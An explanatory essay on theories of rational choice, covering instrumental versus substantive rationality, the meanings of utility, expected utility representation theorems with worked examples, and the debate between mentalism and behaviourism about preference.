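# Instrumental and substantive rationality, and what utility means

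## What do instrumental rationality, substantive rationality and utility mean?

Theories of rational choice describe how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, among its options. Philosophers and economists developed most of them, and computer scientists use them to design artificial agents. In these theories, "rational" can describe a person who is good at getting what they want, or a person who wants sensible things. "Utility", the quantity that a rational agent maximises, can be something people pursue, such as pleasure, or a number that represents their preferences. Writers often switch between these meanings without warning, and "substantive rationality" has two established uses that are close to opposites.

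### Means and ends

Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for this person to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to do nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives a clearer example, in which a person intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on the bike now, yet does not intend to get on the bike. The person is irrational because they combine that intention and belief with no intention to get on the bike, even though there is nothing wrong with the end and the belief may well be true.

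An "end" in this sense is something a person intends, not just something they want. In Way's example, someone wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see a film on its last showing. Having both desires isn't irrational, even though one will go unmet, but intending to do both would be. Instrumental rationality also doesn't require taking every available means, or even the most efficient one. A slow route from London to Paris can be sensible if there are friends to visit on the way. The clear failures of instrumental rationality all involve means that the person believes are necessary.

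Even that is a little too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) adds that the agent must believe it necessary to intend the means *now*. A new doctoral student who intends to get the degree knows that someone will have to file the final paperwork, but doesn't need to form an intention about it yet. The philosopher Joseph Raz has noted that opportunities for the failure may be quite rare under such strict conditions.

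Philosophers call the underlying rule the instrumental principle, and it is surprisingly hard to state. The obvious version, that you ought to do whatever you believe is necessary for an end you intend, has implausible consequences. It implies that a student who intends to pass a class and believes that cheating is the only way ought to cheat. Worse, it implies that anyone could acquire an obligation to do almost anything by first forming a suitable intention, a result that philosophers call bootstrapping.

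One repair restricts the rule to ends that the agent ought to pursue. This deals with the cheat, but Way points out that it also misses real failures. A man who decides to have an affair against his better judgement, and then takes no steps towards it, still seems to be failing at something. So does a person who picks the beach over the mountains, when either would have been fine, and never sets off.

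The other well-known repair is the "wide-scope" principle, which John Broome, Stephen Darwall and R. Jay Wallace have all defended. The "ought" applies to the whole combination: you ought not to intend an end, believe a means necessary for it, and fail to take the means. The student can comply either by cheating or by giving up on the class. This version fits the idea of instrumental rationality well because it applies to every end without endorsing any. But under this principle, dropping the end, or even the belief about the means, is just as good as taking the means, and it is not obvious what reason anyone has to obey it.

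### Coherence and good reasons

The grocery shopper's mistake is one kind of failure of structural rationality, which is coherence among an agent's beliefs, intentions and preferences, whatever their content. Someone who believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he cannot fly is structurally irrational, and an observer can see this without any view on which belief he should drop. The entry on structural rationality makes the same point with a man who thinks that all taxes are illegitimate and that income tax is legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist would tell him to drop different beliefs, but they can agree that he should not hold both.

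Substantive rationality is having sound ends or responding to sound reasons. People usually have this in mind when they say that it is irrational to bet one's life savings on a horse or to believe in astrology. The gambler's attitudes may be perfectly coherent, but there are strong reasons against the bet, and seeing them requires looking at the odds and the stakes as well as at how those attitudes fit together. Similarly, nobody can judge whether an intention to go to medical school is substantively rational without knowing what the applicant has learned about the costs, the chances of success and the career. But none of that information is needed to see that an applicant is structurally irrational if they intend to go, believe that the entrance exam is compulsory and do not intend to sit it.

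A person can be instrumentally rational without being substantively rational. The entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war. He intends to start one, knows which button will do it, and intends to press that button. He is instrumentally rational because he is taking the means to his end. He is also structurally rational, at least as far as the story goes, because his beliefs, desires and intentions fit together. He fails only on substantive rationality, because no one has good reason to bring about a nuclear war.

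But calling the madman substantively irrational assumes a value-based theory of reasons, on which what people have reason to pursue depends on what is worth pursuing. On that theory, he should not press the button. On a desire-based theory, a person's reasons come from what that person most wants, so he should press it. Many defenders of the desire-based theory follow David Hume, who held that reason serves the passions.

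Some philosophers would not use the word "irrational" here. T. M. Scanlon and Broome, for example, have reserved it for incoherence. In one of Broome's cases, Lois has a piece of fish in front of her and does not know that it contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she is hardly irrational if she does. Defenders of substantive rationality reply that it only concerns reasons that a person's evidence makes available, so Lois is not irrational on their view either. Philosophers also disagree about how much of this dispute is about a label. Neither side denies that having attitudes that fit together is different from having good reasons for them.

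Economists' definitions of rationality differ in a similar way. DesRoches and Wells compare two of them in *Pluralism about rationality in economics*. In 1962, Gary Becker defined rational behaviour as "consistent maximisation of a well-ordered function", such as utility or profit. Forty years later, Amartya Sen defined it as subjecting one's choices, including one's objectives and values, to reasoned scrutiny. The madman could easily meet Becker's definition, but whether he met Sen's would depend partly on whether he had ever seriously asked himself why he wanted a war.

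### Weber's and Simon's terms

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) distinguished purpose-rational from value-rational action, a contrast that resembles the one between instrumental and substantive rationality but is different. In Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, action is purpose-rational (*zweckrational*) when the agent weighs the end, the means and the side effects against one another, and also weighs different possible ends. Action is value-rational (*wertrational*) when the agent does something out of a conscious belief in its absolute value, whatever the prospects of success. Weber's examples include people who do what they think duty, honour or a religious calling demands, regardless of the consequences for themselves. He distinguished both kinds of action from those driven by emotion and those driven by habit.

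Weber thought that absolute values always look irrational from the purpose-rational standpoint. The more unconditional someone's devotion to a value, the more irrational it looks, because they pay less attention to consequences. Weber was classifying how people direct their own actions, not judging whether their ends are sound. His examples of value-rational action include devotion to a "cause" no matter what the cause consists in, so both a fanatic and a saint can qualify.

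Weber thought that most real action mixes the types. Jon Elster gives an example in his chapter of *The Cambridge Companion to Weber*, edited by Turner (2000), of a man whose sister was insulted in his absence. The man regards revenge as an unconditional duty, which is value-rational, and then needs a lot of purpose-rational ingenuity to track the offender down. Elster also warns against confusing these types with Weber's separate distinction between "formal" and "substantive" rationality, which mostly concerns institutions. A legal or economic system is formally rational if it runs on calculable general rules, and substantively rational if it aims at a particular result, such as a certain distribution of income.

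The terminology is most confusing in economics. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Herbert Simon defined behaviour as substantively rational when it is appropriate for achieving *given* goals under given constraints. His example is the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. Once the prices, the contents of the foods and the requirements are known, there is one right answer, however anyone arrives at it. Behaviour is procedurally rational, in Simon's sense, when it results from appropriate deliberation. A salesman looking for the shortest route through many cities could in principle list every possible tour, but the number of tours grows much too fast for that, so the useful question is which method finds a good route with a tolerable amount of computing.

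So Simon's "substantive rationality" is close to what philosophers call instrumental rationality, and the madman has it, provided the button works. The match is not exact, because Simon's notion depends on the facts, not on the agent's beliefs about them. Suppose someone wants a gin and tonic, mistakes petrol for gin, and mixes a drink. This person's attitudes are coherent, and the deliberation may have been sensible, but the behaviour is not substantively rational in Simon's sense because it does not suit the goal.

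### Preference, utility and expected utility

The instrumental principle deals with one end and one necessary means, but most decisions involve competing ends and uncertain outcomes. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024) describes a more ambitious idea, the maximising conception of rationality, on which the task is to find the action that best advances the agent's ends taken together, given how likely each outcome is. Decision theorists make this precise with numbers, starting from preferences.

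A preference is a ranking of one option over another. Theorists disagree about whether it is a mental state or a pattern of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another, roughly, as taking the first to be more desirable or more worth choosing. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok, and in Bangkok than in Amsterdam, then the utilities could be 3, 2 and 1. If only the ranking matters, they could also be 500, 7 and 0.

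Expected utility extends this to choices under uncertainty. It is the sum of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an option A with possible outcomes o₁ to oₙ:

EU(A) = P(o₁) × U(o₁) + P(o₂) × U(o₂) + … + P(oₙ) × U(oₙ)

U(o₁) is the utility of the first outcome, and P(o₁) is its probability if the agent chooses A. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest total, or one of them if there is a tie.

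The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60%, and the utilities are as follows.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

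The walker should take the umbrella. But if the utilities were 4 for being dry but encumbered, 2 for being wet and 8 for being dry and free, taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it, even though the order of the three outcomes is the same as before. Expected utility therefore requires numbers that reflect the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. The usual way to measure those gaps is to look at the agent's preferences among gambles.

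### Three readings of utility

Utility is different from money. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli considered a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing. He thought a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it but a pauper could not. The money at stake is the same for both, but an extra ducat matters less to someone who already has plenty. There are three main answers to the question of what utility measures.

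The oldest meaning of utility is a thing people seek, or the tendency of something to produce it. Broome's *Utility* (1991) shows how Jeremy Bentham narrowed the ordinary meaning, usefulness, to the tendency to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", which Bentham treated as the same thing. But there may be no single good that rationality requires everyone to pursue. If we widen the list to include knowledge, friendship and health, it is not clear that there is one correct rate of exchange among them. For example, it is hard to say whether an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's.

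On another reading, utility measures how strongly an agent desires an outcome. Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, use the word this way, and "desire" there covers everything that motivates the agent, including cravings, moral commitments, terror, love, and the wish to be a certain kind of person. Utility combines all these motives, including unconscious ones. Schwarz thinks people confuse this reading with the older one partly for historical reasons. Bentham and John Stuart Mill were sympathetic both to the view that only pleasure and pain matter morally and to the view that only one's own pleasure and pain ultimately motivate anyone, so they had little reason to distinguish what is good for a person from what motivates that person.

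On the remaining reading, utility is only an index of consistent preference. Elster writes that in modern economics utility is "a simple shorthand for preferences". On this view, a consumer has consistent preferences and picks the option they most prefer among those they can have, and the economist summarises this with numbers. The consumer is not trying to maximise any substance called utility, whereas a firm may really be trying to maximise its profits.

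Schwarz imagines a mother who knowingly takes on hardships for the sake of her children. If utility is her own pleasure or advantage, she has chosen the option with less of it. If utility is strength of desire, she has chosen the option with more, because she wants her children to do well more than she wants an easy life. If utility is an index of her preferences, she has also chosen the option with the higher number. But the outcome gets that number because she prefers it, so the number cannot explain her preference.

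## What does a utility function measure?

Nineteenth-century economists would have said that the mother's utility did explain her choice, because they took utility to be a feeling that moves people. The meaning changed over more than a century and a half, and most economists now use "utility" for a number they work out from her preferences.

### From pleasure to rankings

For Bentham, pleasure was both the moral standard and the motive behind what people do. William Stanley Jevons built an economic theory on the idea of pleasure as a motive in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871). A tenth glass of water gives less pleasure than the first, and Jevons argued that exchange depends on the pleasure from the last small amount. Someone with corn keeps trading it for beef until another small trade would not increase their pleasure. Jevons doubted that anyone could measure feelings directly, but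 he thought economists could infer their relative size from what people buy and sell. Francis Edgeworth was more hopeful about measurement. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) he imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument that continuously records a person's pleasure, and proposed the smallest noticeable increase as the unit.

Vilfredo Pareto realised around 1900 that the theory of demand needed very little of this. Suppose a consumer likes six loaves and two bottles of wine exactly as much as four loaves and three bottles. An economist can draw a line, called an indifference curve, through all the bundles the consumer likes equally, and then give higher numbers to better curves. Multiplying loaves by bottles might work, since it gives 12 for both bundles. The square or the logarithm of that product would work just as well, because all three numberings give the same ranking and predict the same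 purchases.

The three functions differ in how much each extra loaf adds. If the number of bottles stays fixed, the product rises by the same amount with every loaf, the square rises by more and more, and the logarithm rises by less and less. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether extra bread brings less and less pleasure, as Jevons assumed. Economists call this kind of utility "ordinal" because only the order of the numbers matters. Most of them didn't accept this view until the 1930s.

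In 1938 Paul Samuelson tried to go further by proposing a theory of the consumer "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept". He started from what people buy at given prices and incomes. His main assumption was that if someone buys one bundle when they could have afforded another, they will not buy the second bundle on an occasion when they could afford the first. This assumption doesn't refer to feelings, or even to mental rankings. Later economists developed his approach into revealed preference theory.

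### Starting from gambles

Six years later, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern brought back utilities for which the size of the differences matters. They needed them because players in a game may choose their moves at random, as a good poker player does when bluffing. The players then face gambles, so the theory requires payoffs that can be averaged.

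Bernoulli had averaged utilities in the eighteenth century, but he reasoned from satisfaction to choices among gambles, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern reasoned from preferences among gambles to utility. As Lara Buchak explains in *Decision Theory*, Bernoulli assumed that the satisfaction a person gets from their total wealth grows as its logarithm, and he used this to work out what a gamble is worth. Suppose someone has an even chance of ending up with $50 or $150. The average amount is $100, but the average of the two logarithms is the logarithm of about $86.60, so by Bernoulli's rule the gamble is worth only as much as a certain $86.60.

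Their result is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising some function. The preferences are among lotteries, where a lottery is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes. In the usual notation, pA + (1 − p)C is a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A ≿ B means the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B means the agent prefers A to B, and A ∼ B means the agent is indifferent between them. A, B and C can be outcomes or lotteries.

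- **Completeness.** The agent can compare any two lotteries: for all A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A.
- **Transitivity.** If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- **Continuity.** If A ≻ B ≻ C, then for some probability p between 0 and 1, B ∼ pA + (1 − p)C.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. For all A, B and C, and any p above 0, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C.

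The notation also contains a hidden assumption that the agent cares only about the overall probability of each outcome. Such an agent is indifferent between a lottery whose prize is a ticket for a second lottery and a single lottery with the same final chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern left the independence axiom implicit, and later writers made it explicit.

None of the four axioms is trivial. Johanna Thoma's survey, also called *Decision Theory*, gives the example of someone who has lived in Germany all their life and may simply have no preference between living in Nebraska and living in Wyoming, which would violate completeness. Continuity implies that if you prefer a dollar to a penny, and a penny to death, you would run some small risk of death to get the dollar instead of the penny. The case for independence is that you will get only one of the prizes, so what you would have got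 otherwise should not matter, though Maurice Allais devised a famous counterexample.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M, the agent likes L at least as much as M if and only if

p₁u(o₁) + … + pₙu(oₙ) ≥ q₁u(o₁) + … + qₙu(oₙ)

where L gives the outcomes o₁ to oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and M gives them with probabilities q₁ to qₙ. Checking that such a function implies the axioms is routine. The interesting direction is from the axioms to the function, and the proof is short if there are finitely many outcomes.

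1. By completeness and transitivity, the agent can put the outcomes in order, so there is a best one, B, and a worst one, W. If the agent is indifferent between B and W, every outcome can have the same number and there is nothing left to prove.
2. When B and W are the only prizes, the agent prefers a higher chance of B. Compare a 0.8 chance of B with a 0.5 chance. Both lotteries give B with at least 0.5 of the probability and W with at least 0.2. They differ only over the remaining 0.3, which goes to B in one lottery and to W in the other. By independence the shared part makes no difference, and the agent prefers B to W.
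3. By continuity, there is a probability u(o) for each outcome o at which the agent is indifferent between getting o for certain and getting B with probability u(o) and W otherwise. There is only one such probability, because the agent prefers any higher chance of B and disprefers any lower one. This probability is the utility of o.
4. Now take any lottery and replace each prize with its equivalent lottery over B and W. By independence, the agent is indifferent to each replacement. At the end only B and W are left, and the total chance of B is p₁u(o₁) + … + pₙu(oₙ), which is the expected utility of the original lottery.
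5. So every lottery is as good as some chance of B, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance. That is the one with the higher expected utility.

### A worked example

Take the traveller from the previous section, who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Cardiff is the best outcome, so its utility is 1, and Amsterdam is the worst, so its utility is 0. To find a number for Bangkok, we offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chances until she doesn't mind which she gets. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 0.7, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.7:

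u(Bangkok) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

Suppose the same procedure gives Dublin a utility of 0.4. We can now predict a choice that we never asked her about. A coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35, so if she obeys the axioms, she will prefer being certain to get Dublin. Bangkok is as good to her as a 0.7 chance of Cardiff, so the coin toss is as good as a 0.35 chance of Cardiff, while Dublin is as good as a 0.4 chance.

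The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. We can multiply every utility by the same positive number and add any constant, and the averages will stay in the same order. Other changes can make the predictions wrong, even if they keep the outcomes in order. The table compares the original scale u with 20u + 10, which is a permitted rescaling, and with eᵘ, which is not.

| | u | 20u + 10 | eᵘ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
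| Cardiff | 1 | 30 | 2.72 |
| Bangkok | 0.7 | 24 | 2.01 |
| Dublin | 0.4 | 18 | 1.49 |
| Amsterdam | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Average for the coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam | 0.35 | 17 | 1.51 |

Dublin scores higher than the coin toss's average on the first two scales but slightly lower on the third, so anyone who averaged the third scale's numbers would predict the wrong choice.

Only this kind of rescaling works. If the averages of some other function v also fit her preferences, then for any outcome o, v(o) must equal the average of v over the lottery she finds equally good. So v(o) = u(o)v(B) + (1 − u(o))v(W), which equals [v(B) − v(W)] × u(o) + v(W). Thus v is u multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

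Temperature works the same way. Twenty degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as ten, because the ratio changes when we switch to Fahrenheit. Similarly, Bangkok has 1.75 times the utility of Dublin on the first scale but only 1.33 times on the second, so it is meaningless to say that Bangkok is 1.75 times as good. The ratio between gaps, however, stays the same. The gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is 7/3 times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff on both scales (0.7 against 0.3, and 14 against 6).

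### Savage's version

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derived them, like utilities, from preferences. He described a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette and must decide whether to add a sixth, which may be rotten, without being told the odds. For Savage, an act pairs each possible state of the world with an outcome. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten.

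Savage's idea, roughly, was that if you would rather win a prize if the egg is good than win the same prize if it is rotten, you must think it more likely to be good. He proved that an agent whose preferences among acts obey his axioms behaves like someone with a single set of probabilities and a utility function that is fixed except for the rescaling in the table. He regarded the axioms as maxims that a reasonable person would want to follow, not as a description of how people behave.

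This stronger result requires stronger assumptions. For every outcome, there must be an act that produces it in every state of the world. As Thoma points out, this means there must be an act that would make you very happy even if the apocalypse happened tomorrow. The agent must also have preferences about all these acts.

Daniel Ellsberg found a more troubling case in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think red more likely. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black more likely. No set of probabilities fits both choices, so people who stick to them do not have a Savage utility function. Ellsberg tried this on leading decision theorists, and by his account Savage was among those who violated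 the axioms and kept their choices (Moscati and Zappia 2024, *Between Worlds*).

### Two meanings of measurable utility

Because differences between the new utilities were meaningful, many economists thought that von Neumann and Morgenstern had found a way to measure the old utility after all. HET Website's *The Early Debates* calls this common conclusion misleading. Moscati and Zappia credit Ellsberg as the first to clarify the unusual sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern used the word "utility".

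In *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954), Ellsberg argued that the two kinds of utility come from different procedures. Jevons and his successors were interested in how much satisfaction people get from things they are certain to have. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers come from choices among gambles, and the two procedures may not agree. Suppose our traveller says that her enjoyment of Bangkok would be exactly halfway between her enjoyment of Amsterdam and of Cardiff, but that she hates taking chances and would not give up a certain trip to Bangkok for less than a 0.7 chance of Cardiff. Bangkok then gets 0.5 on a scale of enjoyment and 0.7 on von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale. Neither number is a mistake; they differ because the second also reflects her attitude to risk.

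Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa listed several fallacies about the new utility in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957). One is to read gaps in utility as gaps in how strongly someone feels. On the traveller's scale, Bangkok is 0.7 above Amsterdam and Cardiff is only 0.3 above Bangkok, but it doesn't follow that she would be more than twice as pleased to swap Amsterdam for Bangkok as to swap Bangkok for Cardiff. Another fallacy is to compare utilities between people. Cardiff has a utility of 1 for the traveller and Amsterdam might have a utility of 1 for her brother, but only because we gave each of them a scale from 0 to 1. We can't tell from these numbers which of them would enjoy their favourite city more.

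### The causal utility fallacy

Luce and Raiffa also warned against saying that someone prefers a gamble *because* it has a higher expected utility. The economist Ken Binmore calls this the "causal utility fallacy" in his *Rational Decisions*. As with the mother's choice, the option gets the higher number because the agent chooses it, just as a football team gets its points by winning matches.

The mistake is a natural one. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory* (2006), starts from how students react when they first learn the theory. An agent who knows the utilities of $100 and $0 can calculate the utility of winning $100 on a coin toss, which is U($100)/2 + U($0)/2. The preferences about the prizes therefore seem to explain the preference about the gamble.

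Whether utilities explain a choice depends on where the numbers came from. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a certain $40 and a fair coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. If we give $100 a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0, we then give $40 a utility of 0.5. It would be circular to explain the indifference by saying that both options have a utility of 0.5, since we got the utility of $40 from that indifference.

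But the circle does not cover choices the agent was never asked about. For example, the traveller's other answers predicted that she would turn down the coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam in favour of Dublin. League points can predict next week's result without causing it, because both depend on how good the team is. Similarly, a utility function may predict new choices because something about the agent, such as how much she wants each holiday, causes both the old choices and the new ones. The successful prediction is then evidence of a cause, but the theorem does not identify it.

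Preferences can also be explained well without mentioning utility. A driver in Britain prefers to keep left because she expects others to keep left and does not want to crash. Her preference between two strategies comes from her preference between outcomes and her belief about what other drivers will do. Hausman (2012), in the chapter *Game Theory and Consequentialism*, argues that game theory is unavoidably a theory of how people form preferences among strategies. This is compatible with Binmore's warning, because the driver's wish to avoid a crash can cause her to keep left even if the number an economist assigns to avoiding one causes nothing.

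The fallacy also affects what "maximise expected utility" can mean as advice. If utility is only an index of preferences, an agent who satisfies the axioms and does what she most prefers is already following the advice, and an agent who violates them has no utility function to maximise. Buchak distinguishes the reading "given your utility function, maximise its expectation" from the reading "be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximise". Only the second is equivalent to the axioms, and it is a demand for coherence. The first is a further requirement only if utility is something the agent has independently of her preferences among gambles, such as strength of desire.

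### Different numbers for the same preferences

The theorem fixes u tightly enough to pick out such a quantity only if we assume that the agent combines utilities by averaging them. If we change the rule for combining them, other numbers fit the agent's preferences just as well.

Let v = eᵘ, which is the last column of the table. Averaging these numbers gave the wrong prediction. Instead, raise each outcome's v to the power of its probability and multiply the results. This is a probability-weighted geometric mean. For two outcomes,

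v₁^p₁ × v₂^p₂ = e^(p₁u₁) × e^(p₂u₂) = e^(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂)

The exponent on the right is the expected utility. Since eˣ rises with x, the option with the highest geometric mean of v also has the highest expected utility. For the coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam, the geometric mean is √(2.01 × 1), or about 1.42, which is below Dublin's 1.49. So the traveller turns down the coin toss on this description too, and the two descriptions imply the same decision in every other choice she could face.

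Bernoulli's gambler shows how u and v can suggest different psychological explanations for exactly the same choices. If u is the logarithm of the gambler's wealth, then v is the wealth itself. A gambler who values an even chance of $50 or $150 at $86.60 may get less and less satisfaction from each extra dollar and average the satisfaction. Or the gambler may care about every dollar equally and combine the possible amounts cautiously, by taking their geometric mean.

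Machina (2008), in *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, distinguishes two functions when discussing the claim that the theorem made utility "cardinal", meaning that the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. The function u, which assigns numbers to outcomes, allows only the limited rescaling described above. But the function that assigns numbers to whole lotteries, like Pareto's, allows any increasing transformation, such as taking e to the power of expected utility, because it is used only to rank them.

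The philosopher Lyle Zynda made the corresponding argument about probabilities in 2000. The draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* works through his example, in which every probability p becomes 9p + 1, so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. In the umbrella case from the previous section, a 0.6 chance of rain becomes 6.4 and a 0.4 chance of no rain becomes 4.6. The new numbers do not satisfy the laws of probability, since they add up to 11 when certainty is 10. But the walker can use a different rule: multiply each utility by the new number, subtract that utility from the product, and add the results. Taking the umbrella scores (6.4 × 5 − 5) + (4.6 × 5 − 5) = 45, and leaving it scores (6.4 × 0 − 0) + (4.6 × 10 − 10) = 36. These are nine times the original 5 and 4, so the walker still takes the umbrella.

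Zynda concluded that people can be represented as having probabilistic beliefs without actually having them. He thought that someone who wants to rely on the theorems could treat degrees of belief as a useful fiction, or hold that only comparisons are real, such as thinking rain more likely than not. They could also use other considerations, such as simplicity, to show that the probabilistic description is the true one.

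*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends the view that 0.6 and 6.4 in Zynda's example are two ways of writing down the same belief, as miles and kilometres are for distance. It takes the same view of a version that replaces each probability p with 10ᵖ and multiplies where the usual rule adds. The same could be true of u and eᵘ. The paper also describes a rival representation that is much harder to dismiss as notation. Suppose the walker thinks the chance of rain is only 0.3, but everything matters twice as much to her if it rains and only 4/7 as much if it doesn't. Taking the umbrella then scores 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20/7 = 5, and leaving it scores 0 + 0.7 × 40/7 = 4, as before. A person who expects rain and a person who expects sunshine but dreads rain are in different states of mind, and we can't tell from these preferences which of them the walker is.

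### Is expected utility the best explanation?

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue further that representing someone as having certain utilities doesn't show that those utilities describe what the person wants. A cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, suffers a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he still prefers, and chooses, the course of action that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, though they no longer describe what he wants.

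This combination seems impossible only if we make a further assumption that ties preferences to beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg argue that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma about what kind of assumption it is. If it is an empirical claim that people's desires match the numbers, a lot of evidence contradicts it. Some people drive three extra miles for petrol that is ten cents a gallon cheaper, and spend more on the extra petrol than they save. Many people will cross town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a computer that costs $2,295. Defenders could add a love of bargains to these people's utility functions, and do the same for every other impulse or habit, but then utility is "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out".

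The alternative is to define utility as whatever number the theorem produces. Evidence can't refute a definition, but this one has odd consequences. People regularly violate the axioms, so most people would have no utilities, and anyone who did would maximise expected utility by definition.

The theorem also gives less support than it seems to for the claim that people *ought* to maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg describe Jones, who has a glass of single malt in front of him. Drinking it has the highest expected utility, given what he believes and wants, but he prefers to pour it down the sink, and does. He has not broken any of the axioms as long as his preferences fit those of some possible puritan. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists have rarely separated the problem of measuring beliefs and desires from the problem of justifying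 claims about how they should fit together. The questions that gave Bangkok a utility of 0.7 were a way of measuring desires, and this method assumes the axioms, so it cannot support them.

The main reply is that the expected utility description best explains preferences that satisfy the axioms, because one set of beliefs and one set of desires, combined by one simple rule, account for an unlimited number of preferences. Thoma suggests that this reply is stronger if there are independent reasons to think that people have probabilistic beliefs and try to satisfy their desires as far as they can expect to, and if preferences are closely related to desires. In that case, the numbers from the theorem probably correspond to those beliefs and desires.

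This is a good reply to the Holmes case. We would not have to rely on his preferences alone, because the injury would also show in what he said, what he feared and what news disappointed him. If it never showed up anywhere, we would have little reason to believe in it. The reply is weaker for ordinary people. Meacham and Weisberg point to rivals of expected utility theory, such as cumulative prospect theory, on which people judge outcomes as gains or losses and give distorted weights to probabilities. These rivals predict human choices better, though Meacham and Weisberg acknowledge that some researchers disagree. If we should believe the best explanation, then for most people it is probably not expected utility theory.

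Simplicity doesn't help much with the choice between u and eᵘ either. Averaging is more familiar than taking a geometric mean, but the two descriptions need the same amount of information about the traveller. Thoma summarises a more principled reason to prefer averaging, from Richard Pettigrew. Utility is supposed to cover everything an agent cares about, so under uncertainty she should go by her best estimate of how much utility she will get. The best estimate is the probability-weighted average, because Bruno de Finetti showed that for any other weighted sum, some such average is closer to the truth whatever happens.

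But this argument works only once we know which scale measures how much the traveller cares. If it is u, she should average u and go to Dublin, as she does. If it is eᵘ, she should average eᵘ, and the coin toss has the higher average, 1.51 to 1.49, so her preference for Dublin would be a mistake. To find out whether it is, we would need evidence other than her choices among gambles of how strongly she wants each holiday.

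## Are utilities states of mind or descriptions of choice?

Some economists think their colleagues should not go looking for such evidence. On their view, an economist who knows what the traveller would choose knows everything there is to know about her preferences. This is behaviourism about preference, the view that preferences and utilities only redescribe actual or possible choices. Mentalism is the view that they refer to real mental states. Most philosophers who write about decision theory are mentalists, while behaviourism is still common in economics. (The names are confusing, because "behavioural" economists want more psychology in economics and are usually the behaviourists' opponents.)

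### The case for ignoring psychology

The present dispute started with "The Case for Mindless Economics", which the Princeton economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer circulated in 2005 and published in 2008. Behavioural economists had been criticising standard decision theory, and some neuroeconomists hoped to explain economic behaviour by what happens in the brain. Gul and Pesendorfer replied that economics is about choices, not their psychological causes. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, break their position into three claims:

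- The only evidence for or against an economic theory is what people choose.
- Two theories that imply the same choices are really the same theory.
- An economic theory should represent choices, preferably as the maximisation of some function.

If two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory, it is pointless to ask whether u or eᵘ measures how much the traveller cares about each holiday, since both fit all her choices. By Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, someone prefers one thing to another if they would choose it given the opportunity. Moscati's *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* (2021) quotes their remark that the terms "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous.

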